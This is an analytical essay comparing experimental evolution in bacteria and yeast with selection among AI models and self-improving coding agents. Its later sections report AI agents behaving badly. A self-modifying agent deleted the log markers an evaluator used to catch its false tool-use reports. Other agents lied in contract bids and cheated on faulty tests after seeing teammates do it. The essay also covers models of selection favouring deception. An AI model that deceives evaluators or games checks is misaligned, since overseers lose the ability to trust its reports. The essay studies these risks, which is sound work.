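Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich thought that the LTEE's conditions had caused most of the delay. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016), they grew *E. coli* in conditions where using citrate brought a much larger benefit. In some flasks, citrate was the only food. In others, they added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations, then left the bacteria for a week before diluting them 100-fold, so citrate was the only food left for most of each week.

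They obtained 46 independent citrate users. With a little added sugar or glycerol, the first appeared after two weekly transfers, or about 12 generations, and refined versions appeared within 100 generations. The mutations were the same kinds as in the LTEE. *citT* multiplied and came under the control of a promoter that works when oxygen is present, and *dctA* became more active.

The figure of 12 generations counts only the doublings that the added food supported. A single mutant needs about 30 doublings to produce a billion descendants, so the successful lineages must have gone through more generations than the average cell in the flask. Many of the refined strains came from K-12, a different laboratory strain from the LTEE's ancestor. With the ancestral strain, 6 of 12 flasks produced citrate users within nine weeks, or roughly 50 generations, but Van Hofwegen and colleagues ended these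 cultures before refined versions appeared.

Even so, the same strain took about 600 times as many generations to evolve weak citrate use in the LTEE as under direct selection.

In the commentary *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments* (2016), Roth and Maisnier-Patin suggest how daily transfers could cause such a delay. Extra copies of a gene arise often but are unstable, and about 1 percent of cells with a typical duplication lose it each generation. If the duplication gives only a 1 percent advantage, cells lose it about as fast as selection can spread it. Extra copies may also slow growth on glucose, and in the LTEE the bacteria return to growing on glucose every day. A week of starvation gives cells with extra copies much longer to multiply and acquire a more stable change.

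Minnich and Hovde went further in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), arguing that the long wait had nothing to do with historical preparation. The LTEE's strain has a broken copy of *dcuS*, the gene K-12 uses to switch on *dctA*, so it also needed a *dctA* mutation. They put the chance of activating *citT* at about one in 100,000 and the chance of the *dctA* mutation at about one in a billion, or one in 10¹⁴ for both. They estimate that close to 10¹⁴ cells had lived in the experiment by generation 33,000.

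The broken gene probably slowed refinement, but the calculation does not explain the replays. If the wait depended only on two rare mutations, early clones should have produced citrate users as readily as late ones. The calculation also assumes the two mutations had to occur in the same cell without help from selection, but weak citrate users without the *dctA* mutation persisted for at least 1,000 generations. Minnich and Hovde predict that if Lenski had started with K-12, all 12 populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly. Researchers could test this by growing K-12 under the LTEE's daily transfers.

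### The reply from Lenski's group

Blount and Lenski answered the 2016 paper in a blog post, which Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) excerpts. They accepted the paper's results but objected to its interpretation. Their 2008 study had already found that citrate users could arise within weeks if researchers put prepared strains on plates with citrate and very little other food. They wrote that faster evolution under those conditions "in no way undermines the slowness and rarity" of citrate use in the LTEE.

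Leon and colleagues later explained why the two sets of results are compatible. In a starving culture, a cell that can use even a little citrate reproduces while its neighbours hardly can. The mutation is therefore useful in almost any strain, even if growth on citrate is slow at first, and it does not have to compete with mutations that improve growth on glucose. Direct selection thus hides the effects of preparation. Preparation mattered in the LTEE because the first step there raised fitness by 1 or 2 percent at most.

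Both sides have a good case about different questions. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that citrate use does not inherently take 31,500 generations to evolve, and the replays showed that a strain's history affected its chances of evolving it under the LTEE's conditions. For other traits, the benefit of the first step may be a better predictor than the number of generations. A population can go tens of thousands of generations without a trait because the first step brings almost no benefit, then acquire it within weeks when conditions change.

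### A new trait from an old gene

Van Hofwegen and colleagues also wrote that "no new genetic information (novel gene function) evolved", because the bacteria only switched on transporters they already had. (Minnich, a coauthor, is a fellow of a Discovery Institute centre that promotes intelligent design, and the phrase echoes an argument common in that movement.) Blount and Lenski replied that, by this reasoning, Darwin's *Origin of Species* contained no new information, because other books had already used the same letters and words.

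The ability to grow on citrate in oxygen was new to the population and gave it access to a large food supply, but the protein that made this possible was old. In the direct-selection experiments, strains from which researchers had deleted *citT*, the gene for this protein, never evolved citrate use. The LTEE therefore measured how long it took to connect an existing transporter to a suitable switch and make the result useful. Evolving a transporter from unrelated DNA could take far longer.

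Every cell in the original population carried the *citT* gene, but none could use citrate in the presence of oxygen. The ability was latent in all of them, so selection was not acting on standing variation, meaning differences already present among the cells. Similarly, if an AI model already had most of what it needed for a strategic trait, a small modification could bring out the trait in a population where every earlier copy had lacked it.

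An old gene in a new role may work poorly for a long time. In the 2020 study, Blount and colleagues grew citrate users for another 2,500 generations, with half of the populations on citrate alone. The citrate-only populations grew better than their ancestors in several respects, but many cells still died, and some evolved strains were less fit than their ancestors in the medium they had evolved in.

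### Snowflake yeast

In *Experimental Evolution of Multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) steadily selected yeast for a new kind of body. They grew ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast in shaken tubes. Every day they let the cells sink and started the next culture with those that reached the bottom fastest. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so this favored any mutation that held cells together.

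Clusters of yeast cells, called snowflake yeast for their branching shape, appeared within weeks and dominated all ten populations within 60 days. Each cluster grows from cells that stay attached after dividing, so its members are closely related. When a cluster gets too large, a branch breaks off and grows into a new cluster, which gives clusters a simple life cycle.

The first step was genetically easy because disabling one gene was enough, much as losing one part was enough to remove the self-copying machine's brake. Later work traced the change to mutations that disable *ACE2*, which helps daughter cells separate from their mothers. Some critics suspected that the experiment had revived an old ability, since wild yeasts can also form clumps. In response, Ratcliff and colleagues evolved clusters in 2013 from a single-celled alga with no known multicellular ancestors.

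Large, strong bodies took longer to evolve. In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) began with yeast that already formed snowflake-shaped clusters and selected for fast sinking for 600 days, or about 3,000 generations. They ran 15 populations, five of which could not use oxygen. All five of these evolved clusters visible to the naked eye, about 20,000 times the size of the original clusters and about 10,000 times as tough.

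These clusters became larger and tougher through physical changes that built on one another. The cells grew longer, which left more room between branches and reduced the strain that breaks clusters apart. The branches then became entangled, so a cluster could hold together even when connections between cells snapped. Selection could favour each change as it arose because even a slightly larger cluster sank faster.

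The ten populations that could use oxygen remained microscopic. Oxygen helps yeast grow faster but reaches only the outer cells of a large cluster, so large clusters lose much of this benefit. A difference in metabolism had led to very different bodies, even though the populations had gone through the same number of generations under the same daily selection for size.

*Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported another reason for the change. The original yeast had two sets of chromosomes. Cells with four sets evolved within the first 50 days and persisted in ten populations through day 1,000, or about 5,000 generations. Their persistence was surprising because yeast with four sets usually returns to two in laboratory experiments.

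Tong and colleagues recreated the genome duplication in the ancestor and found that it gave an immediate advantage, since the cells were larger and longer and formed larger clusters. When the researchers selected against large size, cells with fewer chromosomes returned, which suggests that selection for size had maintained the duplication. The extra chromosomes also made later changes easier. Some cells gained or lost individual chromosomes, and the resulting imbalances helped the clusters become visible to the naked eye.

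A single copying error can therefore change a great deal at once. Counting mutations one DNA letter at a time would miss both the immediate effect of the duplication and the new variation it made possible. But the duplication was useful because it enlarged cells that already stuck together, in an experiment that selected for size every day. It is much weaker evidence that a similar jump could produce a trait whose parts give no advantage until all of them are in place.

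### Evolution without nervous systems or rich social lives

Neither citrate use nor large clusters are goal-directed in the sense that matters for deception or planning. A cluster does not adjust its shape in response to how fast it is sinking. The bacteria do regulate their metabolism, but the gene duplication that let them use citrate did not give them a new way to correct their own behaviour.

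*E. coli* as a species has a goal-directed trait, the ability to swim towards sugar, but it evolved long before the LTEE began in 1988. There is little selection for another trait of this kind in the LTEE, because constant shaking spreads the glucose evenly, so a cell would gain little from searching for food or remembering where it had been.

The bacteria do affect one another. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) describes how cells that use citrate release succinate and two similar molecules into the medium. Both the citrate users and the cells that could not use citrate evolved to feed on these molecules. The two types coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, and a flask that started with one main food came to have at least five. Yet neither type needs to recognise the other, predict its behaviour or mislead it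 for this exchange to occur.

Bacteria and yeast have no nervous systems, and their flasks contain no parents, allies, rivals with reputations or overseers who could be deceived. Selection in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) never favored elaborate strategies, so their absence after 80,000 generations is poor evidence that they need more time to evolve.

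## How many generations selection among AI systems provides

The number of generations AI systems go through depends on what counts as an individual. A company's successive models may amount to two generations a year, while programs that rewrite their own code can go through dozens in two weeks. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks go through nearly seven generations a day, and everyone agrees that the individual is the cell.

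### Successive model releases

*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) dates the language model Llama 1 to March 2023 and Llama 3 to April 2024. Going from Llama 1 to Llama 3 took two rounds in 13 months, or roughly two rounds a year. Ten rounds at that pace take about five years.

Inheritance between releases is loose, because developers who train a new model from scratch do not copy the old model's parameters. Some developers also train new models on the outputs of older ones (distillation). Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count both deployment and distillation as ways a line of models replicates. A trait that depends on one model's exact parameters may disappear at the next release, whereas a trait learned from training data that the releases share can return every time, whether or not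 anyone selected for it.

Developers select among candidate designs before a release, and customers and investors select among the released models. Few models compete in each round of market selection, so the choice of a winner carries little information.

### Fine-tuned descendants of open models

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, provides a much larger population. Its users fine-tune published models (train them further on new data), attach adapters, merge models, or make compressed copies. On 3 February 2026 it held 2,556,240 models, and Wei and colleagues could place 685,139 of them in a network of parents and descendants. Only 29,286 of these, about 4 percent, had both a parent and a descendant, so most derived models had no descendants.

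A few lines of descent are much longer. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found some that were nearly 40 generations from their oldest recorded ancestor. Hugging Face began recording creation dates in March 2022. If the longest lines began around then, they gained about a dozen generations a year.

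The records are missing many links. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 60 percent of the platform's models have no documented parent. Wei and colleagues note that the network omits steps between major versions, such as the one from Qwen2 to Qwen3.

Yudkowsky's method, which counts generations by adding up the fractions of the population that are new, gives a very different answer. The platform grew from 1.86 million models in mid-2025 to 2.9 million in July 2026. Since most old files stay online, this growth amounts to less than half a generation (ln(2.9/1.86) = 0.44). But files that nobody runs hardly compete, so the population of models in use probably turns over faster.

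Downloading a model copies it exactly, but fine-tuning then changes it. Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child models had different task labels in 23 percent of pairs and different licences in 15 percent. If every line of descent had a 23 percent chance of losing its original task label at each step and never regained it, 7 percent of lines would still have it after ten steps, and about one in 35,000 after 40. Uploaders supply these descriptions, so a behaviour stored in the parameters could be more or less durable than a label.

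### Prompts and agent templates

An agent template is a reusable set of instructions, tools and settings that a language model uses to carry out a task. People copy templates as text, so the copies can be exact. They or their AI systems then edit the text, and users select by reusing the versions that work. The Hugging Face networks record models, not prompts, so they can't be used to count the rounds of selection templates have gone through. The number of rounds possible in a year depends on how long each test takes. A team that compared variants every day could complete 365.

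Exactly copied text can produce different behaviour with a different language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that solved 50 percent of a set of programming tasks with the language model used to develop it. The same agent code solved 33 percent with another model and 59.5 percent with a newer one. A selected trait can therefore weaken when a company changes the underlying model, even if nobody changes the template.

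### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The agent came from a system that rewrites its own code. Zhang and colleagues started it with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code, and then repeated four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
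3. The new agent attempts a benchmark, starting with 10 tasks and going on to more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The language model itself never changes. The agents inherit and modify the code around it, including its tools, prompts and workflow.

Over 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

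On SWE-bench, the system ran its 80 iterations two at a time, so a line of descent could contain only about 40 steps. By Yudkowsky's method, the whole archive went through at most about four generations, because it keeps old agents and each new one makes up a smaller share of it. The first child made up half of an archive of two, but the last could make up only 1/81 of the archive. Another 80 iterations would add less than one generation.

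If each two-week run continued from the last, the longest possible line would grow by about 1,000 steps in a year. AI systems can therefore go through that many rounds of variation and selection, though most lines would be much shorter.

### The selection budget

Keeping one variant in k adds at most log₂(k) bits of information per round, or three bits for one in eight.

In the Avida population that Lenski and colleagues traced, a complex trait, the logic function EQU, depended on 35 instructions, each of which could be any of 26 types. Specifying all 35 takes about 165 bits (35 × log₂ 26). This somewhat overstates the information required, because other programs can perform the same function.

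If the market keeps one model in eight at each of ten releases, selection adds at most 30 bits, enough to specify about six of the 35 instructions. If the developer also picks each candidate from 1,000 blind variants before release, that adds about 100 bits, but the total of 130 is still too few to specify all 35.

A thousand agent generations, again keeping one variant in eight, could add 3,000 bits. That is 18 times what EQU needed. At three bits a round, 165 bits take 55 rounds:

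| Unit | Rounds per year | Minimum time for 165 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Major model releases | 2 | 27.5 years |
| Longest fine-tuned lines | About 12 | 4.6 years |
| Prompts compared daily | 365 | 55 days |
| Longest possible line in the Darwin Gödel Machine | About 1,000 | 20 days |

Blind evolution can fall far short of this limit. The Avida population took about 4,360 generations to evolve EQU, so it gained less than 0.04 bits of the trait per generation on average. At that rate, a thousand agent generations would supply fewer than 40 bits. Some of the information that selection adds also goes toward other traits.

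Noisy tests waste more of the budget. If an agent solves 40 percent of tasks overall, its score on a random 60 of them will typically be off by about six percentage points. A developer comparing two agents this way would often keep the worse one if their true abilities differed by only two or three points. Testing each agent on 200 tasks would reduce the typical error to about 3.5 points but take longer.

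All these figures are for blind variants. A developer who knows what the trait requires can write all 165 bits in one round.

### Evidence that the variation is not blind

The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements contained far more detail than selection could have supplied. The run involved 80 choices of a parent from an archive that grew from one agent to at most 80. Those choices could have supplied at most about 395 bits, and picking the best agent at the end another six. At eight bits per character, the total is about 50 characters of text.

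The agents wrote a tool that displays selected lines of a file and replaces specific text, and a workflow that makes several attempts at a task and asks a language model to pick the best one. Fifty characters is barely enough for the first line of such a program. The rest came from what the language model had learned in training and from test logs that recorded where an agent had failed, and mutations in Avida draw on neither.

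But the language model could not reliably predict which changes would help. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. These weaker agents stayed in the archive, and their descendants later surpassed all their predecessors. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent had to build on the latest working version, a bad change made later improvement harder.

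Open models provide different evidence that changes tend to go in a consistent direction. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. Random changes should produce the opposite pattern, so this suggests that developers tend to push models the same way. They also found an ordering of task labels that accounted for 95 percent of the changes between parent and child. But they measured resemblance using the models' labels and documentation, and software that fills in these fields automatically could make siblings look alike even if their behaviour differed.

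### How much faster designed variation can be

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao simulate selection alone and compare it with learning and self-directed search. They change the environment so that individuals should choose one of two actions 60 percent of the time instead of 40. At the start, one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to reduce the growth lost to poor adaptation by 99 percent.

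If the other individuals also learn a tenth of the remaining difference in each generation and pass on what they learn, the population needs 22 generations. If they also try one new variant of themselves per generation, which closes up to half of the remaining difference, it needs 6.2 generations. With ten variants per generation, it needs 3.9.

These ratios depend on the chosen settings. Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction, but real redesigns often don't. In their example, if learning closed less than about 8 percent of the gap per generation, selection alone would be faster in the long run. Because the model leaves out mutation, selection alone works only if the population starts with some well-adapted individuals.

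Lo and Zhao prove that when an evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, agents approach it as quickly as they would have approached the right one, and that trying more variants only gets them there sooner. They cite an agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine that was supposed to stop falsely reporting that it had used a tool. It got a perfect score by removing the log markers that the evaluator used to detect false reports.

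This edit defeated an inspection without a long series of partly successful versions before it. But it does not show that the agent could adjust its behaviour to different inspectors, which a strategic trait would require.

### A system that changes how it improves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure part of the code that agents can edit, so an agent can change both how it does its task and how it designs its successors.

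They ran the system five times, for 100 iterations each, on two tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. The median score on the test papers rose from 0 to 0.71, although the initial zero partly reflected answers in the wrong format. The robot score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. On Polyglot, 80 iterations raised the score from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, a gain similar to the earlier system's.

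Better design and keeping earlier agents both mattered in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. When they kept the improvement procedure fixed, the median scores were 0 for papers and 0.21 for the robot. Without an archive of earlier agents, the medians were 0 and 0.12.

Some agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track performance. These improvements also helped with a new task, grading answers to mathematical Olympiad problems. On that task, the gain from 50 iterations depended on the improvement procedure. The original procedure had a median gain of zero, while procedures that had evolved on the other two tasks produced large gains.

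People still wrote the rules for choosing parents and set the tests in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Harris's tree of designs

Harris replaces biology's small, random mutations with a directed tree whose branches lead from each program to its possible successors. A program could fit in a terabyte of memory in so many ways that the number of possibilities has about 2.4 trillion digits, and nearly all of those programs would crash. Harris assumes that AI systems never return to an earlier design. The population changes according to

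y(t + 1) = QF y(t).

Here y(t) lists the amount of each program in generation t. F multiplies each amount by that program's fitness, and Q gives the probability that each program designs each possible successor. People control fitness by allocating computing power, but they do not control the probabilities in Q.

A program's immediate fitness can be a poor guide to its long-term success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation A's line is three times as large, but after three generations B's is larger, by 4 to 3. Harris captures this with the lineage exponent:

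gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞.

Zₙ(s) is the size of program n's line after s generations. The exponent is the line's long-run average growth factor per generation, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. A line whose exponent is below the whole population's shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

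The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a practical system that uses a similar idea. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

In Harris's model, fitness falls in every generation if each program designs only a slightly worse successor. Harris rules this out with the locking condition, which gives each program at least a minimum chance, η, of leaving a line of exact copies, so a bad redesign cannot wipe out a good design.

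With locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population's average fitness approaches the highest reachable value. This happens because a locked line with fitness b grows as bᵗ, while Harris shows that everything outside the set of fitter locked lines grows no faster than aᵗ for some a below b. If b is 2 and a is 1.8, the rest shrinks 100-fold relative to the locked line in about 44 generations.

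This theorem underlies Harris's result that selection maximises capability and rewarded deception together. If capability can add at most 10 to fitness and rewarded deception at most 3, average fitness can approach 13 only if both approach their maximum.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that AI systems inherit capability and deception independently. If deceptive systems could reach a capability of only 6, their total fitness would be 9, and honest systems, with 10, would win. Lo and Zhao find a different trade-off in their model of human control. Stronger penalties for self-serving behaviour favour real compliance up to a point, beyond which systems do better by faking compliance or evading control.

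The argument also depends heavily on the meaning of "reachable". A program is reachable if a chain of redesigns leads to it from the starting program, each step has a probability above zero, however small, and no program along the way has zero fitness. A random code editor might need longer than the age of the universe to reach a deceptive design that a skilled programmer could write in an afternoon, but the design would be reachable in both cases. If no such chain led to a design that deceives evaluators, selection could not favour deception.

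Harris leaves out several processes that could change the outcome, including communication between AI systems, merging code from different lines, and adjusting designs in response to what people do. Merging could combine parts of a deceptive strategy from several lines. Human responses could make deception less useful or more sophisticated.

### When generation counts from biology stop being informative

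A biological generation count is uninformative when a designer can supply several interdependent parts in one round and succeeds much more often than chance. In the earlier example, a population of 100,000 needed about 50,000 generations to acquire two mutations that were useless separately. If one in 20 of a designer's proposals contains a working pair, the average wait is 20 proposals, and it doesn't matter whether either half is useful alone. A system that tests 20 proposals per round would probably find a working pair in the first or second round.

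The number of generations becomes informative again as the designer's success rate approaches chance. This may happen when nobody understands why a behaviour works or when tests give little guidance. A coding agent can write a new tool directly, but it cannot write a language model's billions of parameters that way. Developers set these mainly by gradient descent, which is also not blind, because it uses measured errors to direct each change.

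Biology remains a useful guide to what happens after a trait appears. A designed trait spreads no faster than an evolved one with the same advantage, and a copying error rate above the error threshold can eliminate either.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents, a language model wrote the new parts, and selection determined which agents it would build on next. Selection added few bits of information, but removing the archive from the hyperagent experiment reduced the median paper-review score from 0.71 to 0. Selection's role here resembles the one Neander describes in biology, where it helps create later adaptations by changing where new variation starts, except that here the variation comes from a designer, the language model, instead of mutation.

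In the main comparisons in both studies, a language model wrote every change. The comparisons therefore show how much the archive and a better designer contribute, but not how a language model compares with random editing.

To test whether selection helps create deception, one could ask the same language model to design an agent for the same task without earlier agents to build on. If the model wrote the complete deceptive strategy at the first attempt, the strategy would have come from the model, and selection could only spread it. Selection would have helped to create the strategy if it appeared only after many rounds, each building on changes that selection had kept.

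## Experiments that apply selection to AI agents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model studied an agent's failures and tried to fix them, so the effects of selection are hard to separate from those of design. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) separated them by hiding the goal from the language model that wrote the changes. Within three generations, selection had pushed identical starting populations to opposite extremes.

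### Twenty agents in a market

Each run lasted 25 rounds and had 20 agents, all using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. In every round, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token condition, errors had no penalty, but each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote cost one unit.

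Agents started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. Each bankrupt agent's replacement received an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round. Sonnet 4.6 also altered the prompts, after being told to rewrite them "with variation". Pilgrim and colleagues told neither the agents nor the rewriting model how payment worked. The agents also had no memory and got no feedback, so they could not plan to stay solvent.

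In a neutral condition without money, the software removed two random agents each round and copied random survivors. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Replacements per round | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37 to 94 percent | 312 to 443 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Tokens charged | 37 to 10 percent | 309 to 160 | 1.99 | 2.5 |
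| Neutral | 38 to 67 percent | 310 to 383 | 2 | 2.5 |

The last column shows the number of generations, counted by Yudkowsky's method. In the accuracy condition, 0.74 agents were replaced per round. Over 25 rounds, that makes 18.5 new agents in a population of 20, or 0.9 generations. Some lines of descent include more rewrites than the 0.9 average, because a successful new agent could soon become a parent.

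The token condition had more turnover because of the payment rules. An agent broke even at 80 percent accuracy in the accuracy condition and at 100 tokens per answer in the token condition. At first, a typical agent in either condition lost over 200 units a round and lasted about five rounds. By the end, an agent with average accuracy gained 70 units a round in the accuracy condition, while an agent with answers of average length still lost 60 in the token condition.

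### What the neutral condition rules out

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, about half the rise in the market that fined errors. Selection cannot explain this, because success had no effect on which agents left copies. The rise must therefore come from the transmission term of the Price equation. If a language model tends to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them, accuracy will rise even if nobody rewards accuracy.

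The neutral rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out a bias in the rewriting. Earlier work by Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gives a reason to expect one. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, they passed texts along chains of 50 language-model agents, each of which rephrased, continued or took inspiration from the previous agent's text. Without any selection, properties such as toxicity drifted towards typical values that depended little on the original text. The texts converged more strongly on these values when the instructions were more open-ended, and "rewrite with variation" is very open-ended.

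A fair test of selection therefore compares the markets with the neutral condition, not with the first round. Final accuracy was 67 percent in the neutral condition, compared with 94 percent when errors were fined (p = 0.041) and 10 percent when tokens were charged (p = 0.005). The comparison with the error-fining market may understate the effect of selection, because the neutral populations went through nearly three times as many replacements, giving a rewriting bias more chances to raise accuracy. The token market provides stronger evidence, because accuracy fell there but rose in the neutral condition. However, drift alone could explain the longer answers when errors were fined (443 tokens, compared with 383 in the neutral condition, p = 0.212).

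### Correlated traits

Selection in the token condition did not reward wrong answers, but accuracy still fell sharply. Biologists call two traits correlated if they tend to vary together, for instance because they share a mechanism. Selection on one then changes the other. Here the shared mechanism is written reasoning, since language models make fewer arithmetic errors when they write out the steps. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection did not create the link.

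Suppose half the agents answer silently and are right 10 percent of the time, and the other half show their working and are right 90 percent of the time. If silent agents leave two copies each because they are cheaper to run, and the others leave one, average accuracy falls from 50 percent to about 37 percent in one generation. The covariance between accuracy and fitness is negative even though the market does not select on accuracy directly.

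The same could happen with deception. If the AI systems best at persuading customers also tended to mislead them, a company selecting for sales would get more deception without rewarding it directly. Harris's model leaves out this possibility because it assumes capability and deception vary independently.

Tests of honesty have a related weakness, since they select for passing the test. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) modelled populations of "beliefs" that each had a test score and a true value. Even when score and value had a correlation of 0.8, repeated testing could leave deceptive beliefs fixed in the population. Deception fell significantly without a loss of fitness only when the simulation combined better evaluators, adaptive tests and new mutations. These results come from a mathematical model, whereas Pilgrim and colleagues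 observed their correlation in working agents.

### Whether the markets built anything new

The evolved prompts are in plain English, so anyone can read what selection favoured. When errors were heavily penalised, late prompts included "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". When tokens were heavily penalised, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Sonnet 4.6 could already do long multiplication in steps or answer without showing any, and the prompts triggered one behaviour or the other without teaching any arithmetic.

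The family trees also suggest that much of the change came from sorting. In eight of the ten token runs, the whole final population descended from one of the 20 founders, which never happened in the neutral runs. The founders started with different prompts because the model had rewritten the original prompt once for each of them. A founder whose prompt discouraged written reasoning could have taken over by one-step selection, or later rewrites could have made the successful founder's descendants write less. Testing each founder's prompt on a few hundred problems would help settle this, and Pilgrim and colleagues have published the prompts.

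Pilgrim and colleagues compare the silent agents to Hendrycks's selfish systems, since they prospered while giving customers useless answers. The comparison fits his definition of selfishness, which does not require intent. But silence was not a goal-directed way of saving money, because a silent agent would have kept guessing until it went bankrupt if the market had begun to fine errors.

The speed of the change is also a poor guide to markets in general. Pilgrim and colleagues used a pilot to adjust the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds, and tested only one model on one kind of problem. Customers who checked the answers would soon stop paying for agents that were wrong nine times in ten. The result is more worrying for work that customers cannot or do not check.

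### Cooperation over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an older experiment on a strategic trait, using models that companies have since replaced. Groups of 12 agents played a giving game. In each round, a donor gave up part of its resources and the recipient received double that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, so generosity could benefit an agent only through its reputation. Donors saw what the recipient had last given and what earlier donors in the same chain had given.

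Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations of selection on a population of 12 AI agents. Each generation lasted 12 rounds, after which the six richest agents survived and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Because half the agents were replaced between generations, the population turned over only about 4.5 times.

Average wealth rose across generations only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in only three of its five runs. In those three, agents gave away 50 to 54 percent of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity to grow, though five runs are too few to establish this.

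The strategies became more elaborate. One from the first generation started by giving 40 percent and then averaged the last three donations in the recipient's chain. One from the tenth started at 62 percent, weighted the last three donations by 76, 19 and 5 percent, and gave less to anyone who had given under 24 percent. It also included a rule to raise donations in the last 14 percent of rounds, but the rule never took effect because agents did not know how long the game would last. More complicated strategies are therefore not necessarily better adapted.

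Rewarding generous partners is a strategic trait, but the first generation already had it. Later generations adjusted how much to give and to whom. It is also unclear how much of this adjustment came from selection, because the agents knew the rules and that the best half would survive, so they could work out improvements for themselves. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new agents based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral condition, and acknowledge that they did not properly test for this kind of bias in new agents.

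### Deception without a population

Agents can also become more deceptive without selection on a population. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one scenario, a client needed a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder could meet the budget but needed 21 days, while the other could meet the deadline but charged at least $6,500. The client saw only the bidders' statements. A separate model compared them with the bidders' true abilities, and its judgements agreed well with human experts' on a sample of 50 sessions.

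After a five-round session, an agent reflected on the outcome and rewrote its own instructions once. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the share of turns containing a falsehood rose in all six models tested, for example from 64 to 78 percent for GPT-5 and from 52 to 68 percent for Qwen3-Max.

The agents had already made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions before any rewriting, so they did not learn to deceive during this process. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that resists invasion by rare alternatives. One rewrite by one agent cannot test that, because no agents reproduced and no honest variants had a chance to invade.

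The reported gains in success are also hard to interpret. GPT-5's share of contracts rose from 6 to 48 percent, but the "before" figures match those from a separate test in which each bidder made a single proposal. Neither bidder won more than 12 percent of the time in that test, even though the instructions told the client to name a winner. The high starting rate of deception is better supported, because 80 to 92 percent of sessions in longer debates also contained a falsehood.

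Agents could also win with honest strategies. In a smaller comparison of ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues advised some agents to compete honestly. One model, Gemini, won every contract with this advice, though about 40 percent of its turns still contained falsehoods. Honest strategies transferred less well to new scenarios than deceptive ones. Qwen's honest strategies won 67 percent of contracts there, while its deceptive strategies won all of them.

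### Cheating that spreads by imitation

A behaviour can also spread through a fixed population if agents copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited code tailored to the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete properly. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated to pass the faulty test, compared with 94 percent of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

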